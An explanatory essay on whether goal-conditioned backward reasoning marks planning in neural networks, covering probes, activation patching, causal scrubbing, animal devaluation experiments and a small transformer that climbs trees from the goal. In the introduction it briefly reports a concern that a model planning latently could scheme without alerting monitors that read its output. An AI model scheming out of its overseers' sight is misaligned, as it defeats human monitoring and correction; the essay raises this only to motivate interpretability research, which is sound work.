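# Goal-conditioned backward reasoning as a signature of planning

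## What it means to reason back from a goal, and how to look for it in a network

In goal-conditioned backward reasoning, a system chooses an action by starting from its goal, working out what would lead there, and continuing backward until it reaches an action it can take now. Researchers look for this process inside neural networks because a network that computes a route to the goal can succeed just as often as one that has learned rules that happen to lead there.

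Suppose an agent is at the root of a binary tree of depth 4. Every node above the bottom row has two children, so the tree has 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves. The agent has a list of the tree's 30 edges and the name of one leaf, Q, which it must reach. For now, it only has to decide whether to step left or right.

The agent could search forward, looking at the root's children, then at their children, until it finds Q. In the worst case it examines all 30 nodes below the root. It could also work backward from Q. The edge list gives Q's parent as J, J's parent as E, E's parent as B, and B's parent as the root, where the agent stands. These four look-ups show that the agent should step to B. Working backward is faster here because each node has two children but only one parent. In a tree of depth 10, the forward search could examine 2,046 nodes, while the backward search would need ten look-ups.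 On a graph where many edges lead into each node, the backward search branches too, and the advantage can disappear.

The agent could instead follow the rule "turn left at red nodes, otherwise right", which doesn't require examining any nodes beyond the current one. If the goal lay to the left of every red node and to the right of every other node on all its training routes, the rule never failed in training, but it breaks when the nodes are repainted.

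Planning is choosing an action by computing, at the time of acting, steps that connect it to a goal. Forward search and the climb from Q are both planning. The climb is a case of backward chaining, which starts at the goal, finds what leads to it, and repeats until it reaches the present situation. Both methods involve look-ahead, meaning that the agent computes later steps before taking the first. The colour rule is a reactive heuristic, a learned rule that maps a cue to an action without computing what the action leads to. It is also a shortcut, meaning that it scores well on the training data without solving the general task. A network may hold many such rules, each valid in some situations, whose contributions add up to a decision. This is usually called a bag of heuristics.

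The searching agent, unlike the colour rule, also needs a goal representation, which is internal activity that encodes what the system seeks, here leaf Q. The representation is causal if changing it changes what the system pursues. A system can have a goal representation without being a planner. If the tree stays the same across trials, training could fill a table with 16 entries, one per leaf, each giving the correct first step. An agent that uses this table is goal-conditioned, because its choice depends on a goal that varies from case to case, and it would pass any test that only named a different leaf. But when it acts, it computes no steps and only retrieves the results of planning done during training. This stored set of results is called a compiled policy. If the tree is rearranged, the table becomes useless, but the searching agent can still find the correct first step by looking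 up parents.

We therefore need to establish that a system internally represents a goal and reasons back from it to its present action. The remaining question is whether these two facts together distinguish planning from learned rules that imitate it.

Distinguishing planners from shortcuts matters partly for practical reasons. Outside its training conditions, a shortcut tends to fail, whereas a planner with an unintended goal may keep pursuing that goal competently, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. If a goal representation is causal, editing it could also make the system pursue a different goal without retraining, which is called retargeting. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also worry that a language model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the monitors that read its output.

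### Older and newer uses of "backward"

The idea is decades older than these networks. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957, used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and chooses an operation that reduces it. To solve 7x + 3 = 2x + 13 this way, one notices that the goal has the form "x equals a number" and that the 2x on the right does not fit that form, so one subtracts 2x from both sides. Subtracting 3 from both sides and dividing by 5 then gives x = 2. The goal guides each choice of step, but the steps run forward from the given equation.

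Backward chaining proper comes from goal-driven proof. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on bacterial infections, stored most of its knowledge as if-then rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the system, illustrates the method with two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". Forward chaining starts from the known fact A and deduces B, then C. MYCIN mostly worked backward. To find out about C, it looked for a rule that concludes C, which led it to B and then to A, and it then checked whether A was true. The argument is equally valid in both directions, but a goal-directed system gathers only the evidence its goal requires. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) borrows the term from this tradition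 to describe a small transformer that climbs a tree from the goal upwards.

Work on language models uses a similar phrase, "backward planning", in a weaker sense. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word, and that representation has two effects. It must cause the model to produce the word somewhere beyond the next token, which they call forward planning, and to produce a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". They contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would most likely write "is" even without the representation, so this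 isn't backward planning.

One link from a later word to an earlier one is enough to meet this definition of "forward planning". Backward chaining, by contrast, is recursive, so the answer to one look-up (J) becomes the starting point of the next (what leads to J?). A model could choose "an" to fit a later "accountant" and still have no mechanism for finding the predecessor of a predecessor. Forward planning in this sense also differs from forward search, because a model can prepare a word without comparing alternatives.

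### How a transformer moves information

Many of the networks that researchers have taken apart for signs of planning are transformers. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, or the symbols of a puzzle) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; each layer reads from it and adds a result to it. Brinkmann and colleagues give the update that a layer makes at each position as a plain sum:

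$$\text{new vector} = \text{old vector} + \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{m}$$

where **a** is the output of the layer's attention heads and **m** the output of its multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. Because layers add their results, whatever an early layer wrote remains in the stream unless a later one actively removes it.

Only attention carries information from one position to another. At each position, an attention head scores that position and the earlier ones for relevance, then brings over a transformed mixture of their contents, weighted by the scores. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from can be separated from what it carries across. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

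We can write the tree puzzle as such a sequence, with the edges in random order, then the goal, then the node where the agent stands. Suppose a network solves it by working at the final position, where it must output the move, and climbing from Q. It first has to copy Q to that position. A head can then find the edge that ends in Q and fetch J, and a head in a later layer can find the edge that ends in J and fetch E. Each fetch needs the result of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many fetches the network can chain in a single pass. The components and connections that carry out such a computation form a circuit. If the network uses this circuit, we should find J at the final position after one layer, E after a later one, and then B.

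### What a probe can and cannot show

The easiest check is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on thousands of trees, records the vector **h** at one layer and position, and labels each vector with the correct answer to a question such as "which node is the goal's parent?". A linear probe computes a probability for each possible answer, softmax(*W***h** + *b*), and learns weights *W* and *b* that give the correct answer a high probability. The network's own weights don't change. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a more familiar example, in which a probe reads the first hidden layer of a translation model and learns to tell whether the input was English or French. If the layer carried no information about the language, the probe's error would remain high.

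High accuracy on fresh examples means that the information is available, but not that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established. There are several ways that information can be available but unused.

The information may simply be left over from earlier processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a representation can encode earlier results that no later computation uses. One would expect this in a residual stream, since layers mostly add to it.

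The probe may also trace the path to Q itself, even if the network never did. The edge list and the goal are both in the input, so a sufficiently powerful classifier with access to the right activations could work out the path from them. This is one reason to keep probes simple. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the common view that a linear probe finds features the model uses while a complex one may infer features it does not, and cautions that the method supports some such assumptions better than others. However, a linear probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

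A probe can also predict future tokens simply because a model's output is regular. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but nobody would call that planning. The same problem arises with the colour-following agent. In its training trees, a probe for whether the goal lies to the left would score perfectly by detecting whether the node is red. Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier work on language models searched for evidence of a goal and treated finding it as evidence that the model was reasoning towards that goal.

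### Changing the computation

To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, one has to interfere with it. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. In the version that Brinkmann and colleagues describe, the researcher stores a component's activations on a clean input with correct answer *r*, then inserts them while the network processes a corrupted input with a different answer *r′*. The measure is the difference in logits,

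$$LD(r, r') = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

and a rise means that the inserted activations have pushed the network towards *r*.

For the tree, the two inputs could share every edge and differ only in the goal, with Q under the left child B and another leaf, T, under the right child C. If inserting activations from the Q run into the T run makes the network step to B, those activations causally affect its choice. They might encode either the goal or the finished answer "step to B". Inserting the same activations into a T run on a second tree, where Q lies under C and T under B, can show which. The network should step to C if they encode the goal and to B if they encode the answer.

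Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the network can no longer do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues that the method of removal matters. Zero ablation sets the activations to 0, and mean ablation sets them to their average over the dataset. Both can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, so a drop in performance may be due more to the unusual activations than to the lost information. Resampling ablation inserts the component's activation from a randomly chosen other input, which keeps the values typical but removes their connection to the current input. If ablation by any of these methods has no effect, the component may still matter, since another component may have compensated for its loss.

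Causal scrubbing turns the procedure round and tests a whole hypothesis by making every replacement that, if the hypothesis is true, should do no harm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head writes the node two steps above the goal. For goal Q that node is E. The researcher finds a different tree, with a different goal, in which E also sits two steps above the goal, and swaps in the head's output from there. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still step to B. The full method works back recursively from output to input, replacing the activations of every component in the hypothesis in this way and giving the components outside it activations from random inputs. The score is the share of performance that survives:

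$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}}$$

Loss measures error, so lower is better. In a made-up example where the intact network has a loss of 0.1, the random baseline 2.8 and the scrubbed network 0.37, the score is (2.8 − 0.37)/(2.8 − 0.1), or 90%. Brinkmann and colleagues' baseline is a model that gives every token the same logit, while Redwood Research shuffles the correct labels. A baseline with a higher loss gives a higher score for the same scrubbed loss, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

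The test can be hard to pass. Redwood Research applied it to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. A simple account of how they work recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance, and several amendments to the account raised that to 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later said he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model bigger than a toy.

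A high score is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If a hypothesis leaves out a component that normally limits a heuristic, scrubbing that component may improve results on some inputs and so hide losses on others. The method also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. If a node is red exactly when the goal lies to its left, the same swaps preserve both features, and the two hypotheses get the same score. Telling them apart requires trees in which some nodes have only one of the two features.

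## Arguments for and against backward reasoning as a mark of planning

The case for treating backward reasoning as a mark of planning rests on how a system responds to change. Suppose the agent at the root of the tree steps left to B because the chain from Q runs through J, E and B. If the goal changes to T, which lies under C, an agent that recomputes the chain will step to C on its next move. It will also step to C if the goal is still Q but someone has moved J, with Q below it, to C's side of the tree. The colour rule gives the same answer in all these cases because it uses neither the goal nor the edges. An action that comes from a chain computed back from the goal should therefore change as soon as the goal moves or a link disappears, while a rule that maps a cue to an action should stay the same until further training replaces it.

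### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists have long applied this kind of argument to rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Both explanations predict the same behavior during training. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between them by making the food unappealing after training.

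In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for one food and also received a second food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats had pressed for sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from pairing food with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When both groups could press the lever again but received no food, the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the controls.

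The control group was needed because illness might put a rat off pressing in general. Both groups had acquired aversions, which later tests confirmed were of similar strength, so the difference in pressing had to come from which food each group now disliked. The main test withheld food (an extinction test), so the rats could not learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are bad. A direct link from the sight of the lever to pressing doesn't involve the pellets, so an aversion to them could not have weakened it.

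Rats don't always pass the devaluation test. In an experiment from *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers went with which cue. When pressing no longer earned sucrose, they pressed the matching lever about equally often whether or not the experimenters had given them an aversion to sucrose. Once pressing delivered sucrose again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others, so they did dislike it. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, and it is the closest animal counterpart of the colour rule.

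A rat that passes the test has some representation of the outcome that affects what it does, but it need not have reasoned backward. It could have reasoned forward from pressing the lever to pellets to disgust, and stopped pressing just as promptly. There is also only one link between lever and pellets, so there are no intermediate steps to look for.

In an experiment by Balleine and colleagues, thirsty rats had to pull a hanging chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get a sucrose solution. After a single session with sucrose, eight rats received a lithium chloride injection immediately and eight controls received it six hours later, which earlier experiments had shown was too late to devalue the sucrose. In the extinction test, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the controls but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the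 rats received the injection immediately, and those that had contact with the sucrose again before the test also performed the first action less often.

If the rats had reasoned back from sucrose they now disliked, both actions should have dropped together. Balleine and colleagues propose that the two actions depend on different processes. On their account, the aversion directly affects actions close to the reward, while earlier actions depend on how good the sucrose was when the rat last tasted it, which changes only when the rat tastes it again. Tests of networks could have the same problem. A system that ignores a changed goal may be unable to plan, or the change may never have reached the representation that guides the action.

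### Planning without reasoning backward

One objection is that backward reasoning isn't necessary for planning, because a system can also plan by searching forward. If every arrow in the tree were reversed, the agent would start at leaf Q and have to reach the root. Each node would have only one way out, so searching forward would take four look-ups, whereas searching back from the root could mean examining all 30 other nodes. An efficient system would search forward here, and it would still compute a chain of steps that connects its action to its goal. Chess has a vast number of winning final positions, so looking ahead from the present position is often easier than working back from one of them.

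A network can also plan both forward and backward. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partially reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that it builds its plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Failing to find a backward chain in a network is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't plan. Finding that it computes no connecting steps in either direction would be stronger evidence.

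### Following pointers

Backward chaining may also be insufficient for planning. When the agent climbs from Q, it looks up each node's only parent and moves on. It never considers a second route or rejects a bad one. A computer does much the same when it traces a folder back to the top directory, and few people would call that planning.

The climb still counts as planning if computing a route while acting is enough. Hanna and Ameisen's two-condition definition of latent planning doesn't require comparing alternatives either. Someone who thinks planning means weighing options will want evidence of that comparison, which an experiment can test for. If Q had a second parent, M, that was cut off from the root, an agent that follows one parent at random would reach M half the time and get stuck, while an agent that searches would abandon M and try J. To show that a network compares alternatives,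 a researcher therefore needs graphs in which the backward chain branches and some branches don't lead to the root.

It also matters where the network gets each node's parent. If it reads the parents from an edge list that changes from trial to trial, it has to assemble a new chain every time. If it trained on one fixed tree, its weights may contain the parents, and it can follow the same 16 routes without using the edge list. In that case, removing an edge from the list would not change its choice.

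### Backward reasoning that happened during training

A third objection is that the backward reasoning may have finished before the agent takes its first step. For example, suppose a corridor has a goal at its left end and four cells to the right of the goal, numbered 1 to 4 by their distance from it. The agent can step left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. A discount factor of γ = 0.9 makes a reward worth 10% less for each step of delay.

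Many methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, build on an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. The value of a cell is the discounted reward that the agent can obtain from there if it acts as well as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

Here *r(s,a)* is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in cell *s*, and *s′* is the cell where the agent ends up. The goal itself has value 0, since nothing more happens there. Start with a value of 0 everywhere and apply the equation to all the cells at once. Each such update of a cell's value is a Bellman backup. In the first sweep, cell 1 receives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the other cells stay at 0. In the second, cell 2 receives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Repeating the sweep gives:

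| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| After sweep 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

Further sweeps change nothing, and a cell at distance *d* from the goal has the value 0.9^(*d*−1). Each sweep spread the reward's influence one cell further back, so this is a form of backward chaining.

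Training can then store a score for each action in each cell. In cell 3, stepping left scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and stepping right scores 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. When the agent later finds itself in cell 3, it compares these two numbers and steps left. It takes the shortest route to the goal from anywhere in the corridor, but while acting it computes nothing about cell 2, cell 1 or the goal. This is a compiled policy. The agent acts for the goal in the sense that the goal explains why it has these scores, but it isn't reasoning about anything. (If training stored only the cells' values, the agent would have to work out which cell each step leads to, which is one step of look-ahead.)

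This agent keeps walking left if the goal moves to the right-hand end. It also does so if entering the goal stops producing a reward, like the rats with a habit. Its first unrewarded arrival corrects the score for stepping left from cell 1, but the scores in cell 2 change only in a later backup. The rats in the two-action experiment don't fit this pattern well. After renewed contact with the sucrose, they performed the first action less often in a test where neither action produced sucrose. An agent that updates its scores only by repeating the actions could not have done that.

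If the agent had a separate set of scores for each goal, like the 16-entry table for the tree, it could turn around as soon as its goal changed without planning. To show that it wasn't planning, a tester would have to block the direct route with a wall and open a detour.

### Block's look-up table

Training could in principle store scores for every possible wall as well. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), an argument against judging intelligence by behaviour alone, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of such storage. He imagined a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is human. Programmers have written out every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.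 It could converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

Likewise, whatever goals and obstacles a researcher chooses to test planning, some table could supply the right first step for each combination. For the tree, the table would need more than 10³⁵ entries, because there are 31!, or about 8 × 10³³, ways to assign 31 names to the nodes, and each arrangement has 16 possible goals. Block's argument requires only that such a table be possible in principle, but someone studying a real network can use the network's size as evidence. If a network with a few million parameters reliably solves newly arranged trees, it cannot be looking up stored answers. It could still be searching forward,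 chaining backward, or applying a set of rules that happen to work on nearly all trees.

### What an agent's competence implies about its knowledge

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can competently achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals it is given, an observer can reconstruct a world model from its policy. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that each action leads from one state to another, though elsewhere the term also covers video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

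The proof works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a push opens a sticking door, and the true figure is 70%. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways, by having the door open on at most *k* of ten pushes or on more than *k*, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. When *k* = 6, "at most" has a probability of 0.35, so a competent agent commits to "more than". When *k* = 7, "at most" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. From this switch, the observer can infer that a push opens the door about 70% of the time, without looking inside the agent or watching the door. Repeating this for every state and action yields the whole model.

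The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let *δ* be its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, and *n* the longest sequence of subgoals for which this rate holds. The error in each estimated probability is then at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with *δ* = 0.1, the bound is 0.068 at *n* = 101 and 0.034 at *n* = 401. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the environment with low average error even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals. The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next state even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

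In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that randomize or cannot observe the whole environment. Acting at random makes the reconstruction less accurate, but it doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

None of this establishes that the agent plans. The theorem covers any sufficiently competent policy, whatever its internal workings, including a giant lookup table of precomputed answers. Someone could reconstruct a world model by querying the table with enough goals, even though the table doesn't use one to choose actions. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, a probe can read information from a network that the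 network doesn't use.

### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume much of what is in dispute, namely that an agent maximises a known measure of success according to a causal world model that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. Even under these assumptions, the agent's behaviour in training may not determine what it will do elsewhere.

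Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types, which differ in ways that nobody observes, and two of the types have blood pressure at a level we can call 1. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree about everything that happens in training but disagree about the effects of this drug. Working through their equations gives the number of patient types that each treatment would help:

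| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| With the second drug, first model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| With the second drug, second model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, though both prefer treatment 1 in training. The data don't show how the three types with a different blood pressure would have responded at level 1, and the two models differ on those responses.

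An agent's past behaviour sometimes rules out a decision. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which is easier to meet when the intervention creates a situation that was common in training. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

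Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. The AI may have learned to pursue its own notion of recovery instead of the biomarker its designers intended. Bellot and colleagues measure its preference between the treatments as a difference in expected success, from −1 to 1. When the goal is known, treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 in the new setting could be as low as −0.4. If we know only that the AI's notion agrees with the biomarker at least 90% of the time when the biomarker indicates health, the lower bound falls to −0.64. If we know nothing about how its notion relates to the biomarker, the bound falls to −1, and we can't infer anything about the preference from the AI's behaviour.

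This result is compatible with the theorem about world models because the two concern different changes. Richens and colleagues vary the goal and keep the environment fixed, whereas Bellot and colleagues vary the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge. An agent might reach every goal in its environment even if no one could tell from its policy whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but the direction matters once someone intervenes on one of them. A network that copes with altered links is therefore better evidence of planning than one that copes only with new goals.

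### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is any objective fact about goals for such tests to find. Part of their argument concerns a measure from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), which counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it is optimising for that goal predicts its decisions. In a maze where a black hole swallows a mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that seeks the black hole, and whether the measure counts the wandering mouse as a seeker depends on how someone formalises the situation. They also ask how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three descriptions fit what it does.

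Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, had already stressed the observer's role. Samengo calls behaviour goal-directed when many starting points lead to the same end, as when a football from anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. The agent that reads stored scores in the corridor fits this description as well as any agent that searches.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. They also cite work on mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task without needing to represent a particular goal. A goal may lie partly outside the agent, as with a mouse that finds cheese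 by looking for something yellow.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Rajcic and Søgaard draw. Their classifiers take raw weights from separately trained networks as input, and very different weights can compute the same function. Researchers studying planning usually examine activations within a single network, which can encode a goal consistently even if other networks encode it differently. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the failure. The finding about mice is harder to dismiss, because a network that tracked only its progress could reach its goals without having anything that a search for a goal representation would find.

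Experiments can partly settle how finely to describe a goal. If an experimenter puts white cheese in one corner and a yellow block in another, the mouse's choice will count against either "cheese" or "something yellow" as a description of its goal. Some finer distinction will always remain untested, so any claim about a goal is relative to the alternatives considered. But which corner the mouse runs to doesn't depend on the observer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly defends formal measures on the grounds that they make the candidate goals explicit. It concedes that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some objective, not that the objective is the agent's own.

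Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite both their paper and the one by Bellot and colleagues as reasons not to rely on behaviour alone, and combine behavioural tests with probes. They add that a system that keeps failing may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it.

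### Four questions for each system

The arguments above suggest four questions to ask about any system that seems to plan.

1. **Does the system represent the goal?** A researcher should be able to read the goal from its internal activity even when the goal no longer goes along with its usual cues, as when someone repaints the nodes.
2. **Does that representation drive its action?** Replacing the code for Q with the code for T should send the agent towards T, including on trees where this requires a different first step from the usual one.
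3. **Does it represent the intermediate steps, and do they affect what it does?** For the climb from Q, these are J, E and B. Replacing E with a node on the other side of the tree should change both the later steps of the chain and the agent's move.
4. **Does it recompute the chain for new goals and obstacles?** The test cases should combine goals and links in ways that training did not include, and should be too numerous for the network to have stored the answers.

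Richens and colleagues warn that interventions can lead to circular reasoning. Expecting an agent to adapt sensibly after someone edits its internal model of the world comes close to assuming that it has one. The danger is smaller if the researcher predicts a specific wrong move by the agent before making the edit, because the prediction can then fail.

Applied to the simple agents, the questions have these answers:

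| | Represents the goal | Goal drives action | Steps represented and causal | Recomputes the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | No | No | No | No |
| Stored scores for one goal | No | No | No | No |
| Stored scores for every goal | Yes | Yes | No | No, it retrieves an answer |
| Climb through parents stored in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | For new goals only |
| Climb through parents listed in the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
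| Forward search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two agents get the same answers because both plan. A researcher can tell them apart only by the order in which the steps appear. The climb reaches J first and B last, while forward search examines B before it can reach J.

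## A small transformer that finds paths in trees by starting at the goal

In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues showed that a small transformer had learned to solve tree puzzles in much the same way as the invented agent that climbs from Q. This appears to be the first detailed account of a circuit that works backward from a goal. Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues had already described attention heads that seemed to step backward from the goal in *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (2023), a short hackathon report, and two of that group later worked on the longer study.

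### The task and the network

Each puzzle is a tree of 16 numbered nodes in which no node has more than two children. The tree need not be balanced, so the goal may be one edge from the root or more than a dozen. The prompt lists the 15 edges in shuffled order, then names the goal, which is a randomly chosen leaf, and the root. The network has to output the path from the root down to the goal, one node at a time. In one of the paper's examples, the root is 10 and the goal is 9:

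```
10
├── 3
│   ├── 1 ── 15 ── 9  (goal)
│   └── 7
│       ├── 5
│       └── 6 ── 13
└── 14
    ├── 4 ── 0
    │        ├── 2
    │        └── 11
    └── 8 ── 12
```

The correct output is 3, 1, 15, 9. The first move is the hardest, because the edges that touch node 10 don't show whether 9 lies below 3 or below 14. The network can't output intermediate steps before answering, so it has to determine which branch leads to 9 in a single pass through its layers.

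The transformer has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees and tested it on 15,000 others. It got every node of the path right in 99.7% of the test trees.

Memorization can't explain this result. The paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees. This overcounts, partly because an edge list doesn't distinguish a left child from a right one, but a stricter count still gives about 3 × 10¹⁷, or two trillion possible trees for every one in the training set.

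### One level per layer

Each edge in the prompt takes up two tokens, the parent followed by the child. At every child token, the attention head in layer 1 copies in the parent just before it, so the position of the 9 in "15 → 9" now holds the whole edge. At the positions where the network produces its path, the same head copies in the goal. It can do both because its weights direct its attention by position and the layout of the prompt never changes.

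The heads in later layers do the climbing. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node most recently fetched, looks for the edge in which that node is the child, and copies the parent to the final position. They write this as

$$[A][B] \ldots [B] \rightarrow [A]$$

The head is an induction head in reverse. It can find B and retrieve A only because layer 1 has already stored the two together.

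For the example tree, the final position fills up as follows:

| Layer | Edge the head finds | Node it writes at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (copies the goal) | 9 |
| 2 | 15 → 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 → 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 → 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 → 3 | 10 |

The path starts at node 10, so the climb is complete, and the network outputs 3, the node it fetched just before 10. It then repeats the procedure from node 3. It copies the goal again, connects 9 to 3 in only three fetches, and outputs 1.

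The first layer prepares the edges and each later layer can climb one edge, so a network with *L* layers can climb at most *L* − 1 edges, or five in this six-layer network. When the root is only four edges above the goal, as here, the head in layer 6 doesn't fetch another parent. It is less clear how the network detects that it has arrived. Sheshadri and colleagues guessed that the multilayer perceptrons check whether the last fetch has reached the current node, but the later paper doesn't test this.

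### Evidence for the climb

Brinkmann and colleagues first used linear probes, training each on 8,000 examples and testing it on another 8,000. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and has a maximum of 1.

| What the probe tries to read | Position | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
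| The whole edge | Parent token | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The whole edge | Child token | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The goal | Path positions | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The parent token never holds the whole edge, because the child comes after it and tokens can't attend to later ones. The probe scores before layer 1 show that the information wasn't there to begin with. Since each probe reads only one position, it could not have collected the information from the rest of the prompt itself, so layer 1 must have moved it.

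The main evidence for the climb itself is causal scrubbing, which tests the hypothesis that the head in layer *ℓ* writes the node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal. In the example, the head in layer 3 should write node 1, so the network should still work if that head's output is replaced with its output from any other tree in which node 1 is two edges above the goal.

For paths of up to five edges, Brinkmann and colleagues recovered close to 100% of the network's performance after such swaps. On longer paths, swaps in the first four layers still mostly preserved performance, but swaps in layers 5 and 6 made the network give high probability to wrong nodes. That can be worse than giving every token the same logit, which is why the score can fall below zero. The heads in those last two layers must be doing something else when the goal is far away.

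The researchers also multiplied out the relevant weight matrices and found that the head in layer 2 matches the goal against child tokens, as a deduction head should. They could not do this for later layers because the multilayer perceptrons had altered the signal too much, so the evidence for those layers comes mostly from scrubbing.

As a further check, to show the climb in progress, the researchers removed the last few layers, trained a linear map to predict the next node from the output of the remaining layers, and drew the predictions on the tree. They did this for four examples, with paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges. The trained map has the same limits as a probe.

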